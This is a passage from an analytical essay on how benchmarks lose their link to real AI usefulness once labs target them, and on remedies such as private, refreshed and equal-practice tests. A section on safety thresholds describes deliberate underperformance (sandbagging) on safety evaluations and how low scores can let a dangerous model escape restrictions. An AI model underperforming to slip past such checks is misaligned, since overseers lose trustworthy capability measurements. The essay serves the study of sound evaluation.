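The difference matters because OpenAI did not give the agents a fixed set of tasks. Suppose researchers at first delegated only the kind of task that agents complete 25% of the time, then switched 39% of their requests to the kind that agents complete 79% of the time. Overall success would rise from 25% to 46% even if the agents had not improved. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) also says that better models and better choices about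 what to delegate could both explain the rise.

The bias could also go the other way. OpenAI observed in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If tasks became harder even within the two-to-four-hour band, the rise to 46% would understate the improvement.

To measure success in the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each session and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures may not be directly comparable.

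In OpenAI's series of figures, usefulness roughly doubled in seven months. This is good evidence that agents became more useful, but it cannot show whether use improved more slowly than benchmark scores. Leading scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23%, almost the same starting level as in OpenAI's series, to 80.3% in eight months, but the two series start at different times and involve different work, and many SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. OpenAI's researchers also chose what to delegate partly according to what they thought agents could do, whereas nobody chooses benchmark tasks that way.

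Spending on agents grew even faster than their success rate. The median researcher's agent use was worth just over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Emberson fits a similar trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The researchers do not pay these bills themselves, and some of the growth comes from more expensive models. In interviews for the November report, they complained about agents' poor research judgement. But in a survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep access to the best agents, which suggests respondents find the agents valuable.

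### Evidence that use rose faster than scores

Some programmers say AI models suddenly became more useful in late 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. Willison called this an inflection point, at which small improvements in the models crossed "an invisible capability line" and made much harder problems solvable. *November Inflection* (2026), a post on Martin Fowler's website, is by someone who stopped writing code by hand at about that time, after almost four decades of programming.

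The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the six months around then. If the accounts are right, usefulness rose faster than the most widely quoted programming score, whereas a growing gap would mean the score rose faster. This can happen when jobs take many steps. In the ten-step example, raising a model's success rate on single steps from 90% to 99% raises the share of jobs it completes from 35% to 90%.

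These are the impressions of two enthusiastic users, and the second account quotes the first. Anthropic's internal figures suggest a similar change on a larger scale. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a drawback because an AI judge did badly on the Remote Labor Index.

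Progress on clearly defined tasks was also speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. These gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals, so performance in use might rise more slowly than scores, even if it rises steeply. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

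In an earlier attempt by Epoch AI to automate a researcher's job, AI failed every task. By October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average on a collection of Epoch's regular work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. The two results are not directly comparable, because Epoch expanded the set of tasks in between and the 65% is a share of the points on a marking scheme, not a share of tasks completed.

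Customers' spending is another indication of how well models perform in use. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that, if sustained, would have multiplied it by eight in a year. Companies rarely keep paying for a tool that doesn't work, even if its benchmark scores are high. But revenue also grows when existing models reach new customers, so it doesn't measure how useful a model with a given score is.

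### Measures of real work as targets

A lab could also try to raise its scores on any of these measures. The Remote Labor Index is partly protected because Scale Labs publishes only ten of its projects and keeps the other 230 private. This prevents models from memorizing the private projects, but a lab could still commission thousands of similar ones in the same Upwork categories and train on them, much as labs already buy training environments that resemble programming benchmarks. The index leaves out work that requires talking to clients, so a lab that focused on raising its score would have little reason to make its models better at that work.

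Training for such a measure would often be useful. A model that learned to satisfy freelance clients on every kind of project would be a better model, and human evaluators who open the files are harder to fool than automated tests. The closer a measure is to what customers pay for, the less a lab can raise its score without helping those customers. But the 240 projects are a sample, so performance on them could improve more than performance on freelance work in general.

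OpenAI's success rate is easier to influence, since researchers could raise it by delegating only simple tasks. It has little value as a target while it is just an internal statistic, but OpenAI argues that companies should have to publish measures of how much AI is speeding up their research. If regulators acted on those measures, a lab that feared restrictions would have a reason to make its figures look low, while one seeking investors would want them high, so the same figure from two labs could mean different things.

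METR notes that open-source projects may adopt different standards as agents write and review more of the code. A rising acceptance rate could then reflect more tolerant maintainers instead of better fixes.

### The data that would settle the question

To test the Lucas argument directly, researchers would need to measure the same real-work outcome for models built before and after a benchmark became a target. They could use most of the design of METR's maintainer study, but they would need to add more models, a clear date at which the reward for a high score changed, and a second benchmark for comparison.

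February 2026 is a possible dividing date for SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI began recommending the benchmark that month. Researchers could take about 20 models released before then and 20 released after, from several labs. They should leave out models released in the first few months after the recommendation, since labs had done much of the work on those before it.

All 40 models would then attempt the same new tasks, taken from software projects that are in neither version of SWE-bench. The models would need the same harness and budget, to avoid the problem in the Remote Labor Index, where newer models also had better tools. Maintainers would review the fixes without knowing which model wrote them. Old and new models' fixes would be mixed and reviewed in the same weeks, so that any change in the maintainers' standards affected both equally.

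Next, the researchers would estimate how acceptance rises with the SWE-bench Pro score among the older models, and use that relation to predict acceptance for the newer ones. If the newer models did as well as predicted, the relation would have held. If they fell short, the relation would have changed, though not necessarily because of targeting. Newer models might all be better at short, tidy problems than at real projects, for example because of a new training method.

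The second benchmark would help separate these explanations. It should test similar programming skills, but labs should have had little reason to care about it. Suppose the older models' results on SWE-bench Pro imply that maintainers will accept 50% of a newer model's fixes, but they accept only 35%. If the second benchmark predicts about 35%, only the targeted benchmark has lost its relation to real work, as the Lucas argument implies. If the second benchmark also predicts 50%, the cause is probably something that affected both.

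This would be expensive but feasible. METR had maintainers review 296 fixes written by AI models. Testing 40 models on 95 tasks each would produce 3,800 fixes, and if a little over half passed the tests, maintainers would have to review about 2,100. In the example in the section on statistical tests, 40 models were enough to detect the change about 90% of the time, but that assumed capability was measured exactly. With 95 tasks per model, each acceptance rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the study would need more tasks to detect the change as often.

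Researchers can't wait indefinitely to compare models built before and after a benchmark became a target, because companies withdraw old models from sale. Once the earlier models are gone, researchers can no longer give them new work and would have to rely on whatever real-work results were already recorded. Models with downloadable weights will remain available, but they may not be representative of models from the labs whose scores attract the most attention.

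## Measurement that allows for the labs' response

Lucas proposed comparing policy rules instead of single decisions, and working out how people would behave once they knew the rule. His policy equation included a random disturbance, so people could know how a government generally behaves without knowing its next move. A benchmark organizer can similarly announce how it will choose, run and score the items while keeping the items secret. Researchers have proposed several rules for testing models, but each leaves labs some way to raise a score with little effort.

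### Private tests

Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so a private test may not stay private for long. ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark, has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, one semi-private and one private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that the semi-private set may have leaked, because commercial models have already been tested on it. ARC Prize (2025), the organization that runs the benchmark, planned to score that year's contest entries on the private set only once, after the contest closed.

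ARC Prize protects the semi-private tasks by having developers agree not to retain the data and by releasing a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap can mean the semi-private ones have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models become good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets.

Another weakness is that a lab may own the test. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI owns the 300 FrontierMath questions it commissioned. In a statement reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the questions it could see. The held-out results described earlier give no sign that OpenAI broke this agreement.

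Even if nobody sees the tasks, developers learn about them from their scores. By 2024, ARC's organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If every entry had had an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the best would have scored about 69% by luck. Real entries resemble one another, so luck would raise the top score less, but developers who keep whatever raised their score will gradually fit their models to those 100 tasks.

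In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed that leaderboards publish a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this protection weakens when a leaderboard has several criteria, because an entry can then be the best in many ways. The number of test items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when there is one criterion, but with the square root when there are enough criteria. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore takes twice as many items in the first case and ten times as many in the second.

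Allouah and Duchi also simulated attacks on four language-model leaderboards by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the leaderboard showed task-by-task results, the final entry came first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 95% of trials. When it showed only overall scores, this happened in 49%. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

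In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues make the proposal closest to Lucas's known rule. If an organizer publishes a fixed list of tasks, a lab that cares only about its score has no reason to improve at anything else. They suggest drawing tasks at random from a private collection instead. The lab then does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up, which may include some the organizer has never thought of.

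Labs also learn from each draw what to expect. For a lab that starts with an accurate idea of what society needs, Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far its model will fall short of the most useful one. The limit is proportional to kt/(kt + N), where k is the number of tasks revealed in each round, t is the number of rounds and N is the number of tasks that exist. If N is 400, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds of 4 tasks, and 44% after ten rounds of 32. But small draws give noisy scores. If a model's results vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 4 tasks has a standard error of 15 points, compared with about 5 for 32 tasks. So far, mathematical proofs and a simulation support this scheme, but there is no data on how labs respond.

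*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam in which developers submit frozen models before anyone reveals the tasks. A lab could no longer test 27 variants and publish the best result, but it could still train its model for the kinds of task it expected.

### Refreshed items

LiveBench, a collection of language-model tests, replaces questions regularly, and LiveCodeBench keeps adding newly published programming problems. Memorized answers don't help with new questions until those questions leak too. But if the new questions are the same kind as before, models can still benefit from practice on similar ones. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a finding that most methods of avoiding contamination don't manage both to resist it and to keep the test faithful to the original.

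Truong and colleagues therefore want organizers to change the mix of tasks as well as the items. Audits of a test's coverage and users' reports of failures can show which kinds of work the test neglects. In their simulation, a lab's specialization kept increasing if the organizer never corrected such gaps, but peaked and then declined if the organizer did. Correction may be slow in practice. They note that HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

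Refreshing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. If batches of questions vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 3 points, a model that is 4 points better than last year's has about a one in six chance of scoring lower on the new batch than last year's model did on the old one. Running last year's model on the new questions solves this, if its developer still offers it.

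### Equal practice before the test

A model's score before further training can be a poor guide to its score afterwards. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that base models' scores on tests like MMLU correlated only weakly with their results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after post-training. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that a base model with a lower initial score can overtake a higher-scoring one after enough fine-tuning on the same data.

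The train-before-test method gives every model the same fine-tuning before testing it. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks' rankings agreed, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from about 76%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

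Fine-tuning might have created this agreement. To check, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in any model's training data. For base models, the ranking on this test before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (an average τ of 0.78). The method therefore seems to uncover a difference that already existed between the models.

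However, benchmarks can rank models similarly without showing which models are better at useful work. Most of these 24 were multiple-choice tests, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes consistent rankings easier to get. The choice of practice material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, which needs only one solved example, it varied by less than 1 point.

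Equal practice also does not remove the advantage a model gets from memorized answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* concludes that researchers cannot assume public base models are uncontaminated. Some commercial developers also make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models how labs would respond to the method, assuming that each lab knows its rivals' true capabilities and earns a reward that depends on its rank. If overtaking the next lab costs less than the higher rank is worth, no stable outcome exists. The weaker lab pays to overtake, and the stronger lab pays to get back in front. The weaker lab then stops spending, which makes the stronger lab's spending pointless. If overtaking costs more than the higher rank is worth, no lab spends anything on the benchmark and the ranking is correct.

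When every model gets the same practice before a test, overtaking another model takes more extra training, because training brings diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues fitted learning curves to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without prior practice, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of practice for every model, they estimated that it would take at least 384,668. That estimate is extrapolated from the fitted curves and covers only one family of models on one benchmark. They also ignored noise in the scores and assumed that all benchmark-specific effort is the same kind of training that the organizer provides.

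### A lab that can buy practice

To compare the tests, take the lab from the earlier example, for which broad effort costs 4. Its benchmark-specific effort now comes in two kinds, memorizing items and practising the format, each still costing 1. The lab earns 1 for each point of score. A rival ignores the benchmark and makes its model 0.5 units more useful, which adds 0.5 points to its score on any of the tests.

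Refreshing the items makes memorization worthless. Equal practice gives both models the same extra points, which the table leaves out. It also leaves little more to gain, so we assume that each further unit of the lab's own practice adds 0.1 points instead of 1.

| | Fixed public test | Refreshed test | Equal practice, public items | Equal practice, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from broad effort | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
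| Points from practising the format | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Points from memorized items | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lab's total gain | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 0.26 |
| Share of the gain that is useful | 11% | 20% | 20% | 96% |
| Leader (the rival gains 0.5) | Lab | Lab | Lab | Rival |

The more useful model ranks first only with both equal practice and new items. Either one alone removes one shortcut, and the lab still wins by using the other. The assumed value of 0.1 is cautious compared with the figures from Chen and colleagues, where the effort needed to change the ranking rose about 20,000-fold.

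The lab's broad effort is the same in all four columns, so in this example better measurement shows that the lab's model is weaker but doesn't improve it. Better measurement does free nearly all of the 1 unit the lab had put into benchmark-specific effort, and the model would improve if the lab moved those engineers and chips to broad work.

If the costs were reversed, so that broad effort cost 1 and benchmark-specific effort cost 4, two-thirds of the gain on the fixed public test would be useful. An organizer might then reasonably decide that the remedies aren't worth the trouble.

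### Weights, audits and recalibration

The optimal weights derived earlier allow for the lab's response most directly, because the formula includes the lab's costs. The weights stay optimal only while those costs stay the same. Haupt and colleagues also describe their estimates as proxies for the quantities in the formula. In their model, the designer sets how much a lab earns per point, but Chen and colleagues point out that real organizers don't control what a high rank is worth. Halving every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so labs would get the same publicity and customers. An organizer can still move weight from one item to another, and labs would then look for the cheapest way to improve on the items that gained weight.

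Audits give readers the information they need to discount a score. Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail should include the results of any review, requirements that the tests assume but the task descriptions omit, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one such benchmark, Expert-SWE, but gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks.

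Disclosure may not change what labs do. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it noted that its checks had flagged possible memorization on some SWE-bench problems, but it still published the scores. Detailed labels could also help a lab that wants to cheat, by showing which tasks have tests that an incomplete fix can pass.

Recalibration means repeatedly checking scores against real work and updating the relation between them. Suppose labs' efforts add 5 points a year to scores without improving capability. If each point of score adds 0.8 points to the estimate of capability, the estimate drifts upwards by 4 points a year, so annual recalibration keeps the error below 4 points. This works as long as the drift is steady. If a large buyer suddenly starts choosing models by their scores, labs may respond well before the next recalibration. Economic forecasters who re-estimated their equations faced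 the same limitation.

### Scores as safety thresholds

In the cases discussed so far, a higher score has always been better for the lab, but under a safety framework it can lead to more restrictions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy for deciding which safeguards its models need as they become capable of causing severe harm. OpenAI says that capability measurements inform decisions under the framework, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. If a high score would delay a release or require costly safeguards, the lab has a financial reason to prefer a lower one.

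A relation estimated from leaderboard data could then be badly wrong, even if nobody cheats. In the earlier numerical example, after labs had unevenly targeted the benchmark, a score of 80 implied a capability of 60. Suppose a regulator wants to restrict models above that capability and sets the limit at a score of 80. If labs make no special effort to raise their scores on the safety test, the relation from before targeting applies, and a score of 80 implies a capability of 74. The limit should have been 62.5. Models with capabilities between 60 and 74 would escape the restriction because their developers had not prepared them for the test.

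Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would widen the error. Haupt and colleagues list it among the ways labs distort published results. A lab can also get a low score unintentionally, by using a basic harness, allowing few attempts or stopping its search for better prompts early. An outsider would find it hard to tell this from sandbagging.

A lab may also gain a great deal from a lower score if its model is just above the limit, but it gains nothing if its model is far below. The relation between score and capability is therefore least reliable near the limit, where the decision depends on it most.

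Hiding the items prevents a lab from inflating its score but does little to stop it from scoring too low. Practice before the test is more useful for this because it can bring out ability that a model doesn't show at first. On a benchmark of clinical decisions, Wang and Heckel found that base models did much better after practice and reached an accuracy comparable to doctors'. A regulator could require such practice and have someone other than the lab carry it out.

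Faulty test items also matter more. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is. On a leaderboard this is unfair to the model's developer, but under a safety framework it could let a dangerous model through.

Customers reward high scores on ordinary benchmarks, which provides a partial check on safety test results. If a model does very well on public programming tests but poorly on a safety test that needs similar skills, evaluators have a reason to investigate.

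### The case for open, fixed targets

Elaborate remedies are expensive. Giving models equal practice, for example, means fine-tuning every one of them for every benchmark, although Zhang and colleagues expect that fewer benchmarks would then be enough. A team that only wants to know whether its latest change helped can use a fixed public test and get an answer the same day.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI did not correct FrontierMath's many errors until June 2026, 19 months after releasing the benchmark. By contrast, anyone can inspect the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and independent reviewers have done so. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

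Open targets have also driven much of the field's progress. Quanta Magazine reports that on a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012, a neural network's decisive win on ImageNet started the deep-learning revolution. In both cases, researchers with rival theories could not easily dispute the result, because everyone had used the same test. A benchmark that changes every month, or that only its owner can run, would settle such arguments less convincingly.

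ImageNet's record is evidence for giving competitors equal practice as well as for keeping benchmarks open, since they all trained on the same photographs. Zhang and colleagues recommend releasing practice data with new benchmarks, which would partly restore equal practice while keeping the target public.
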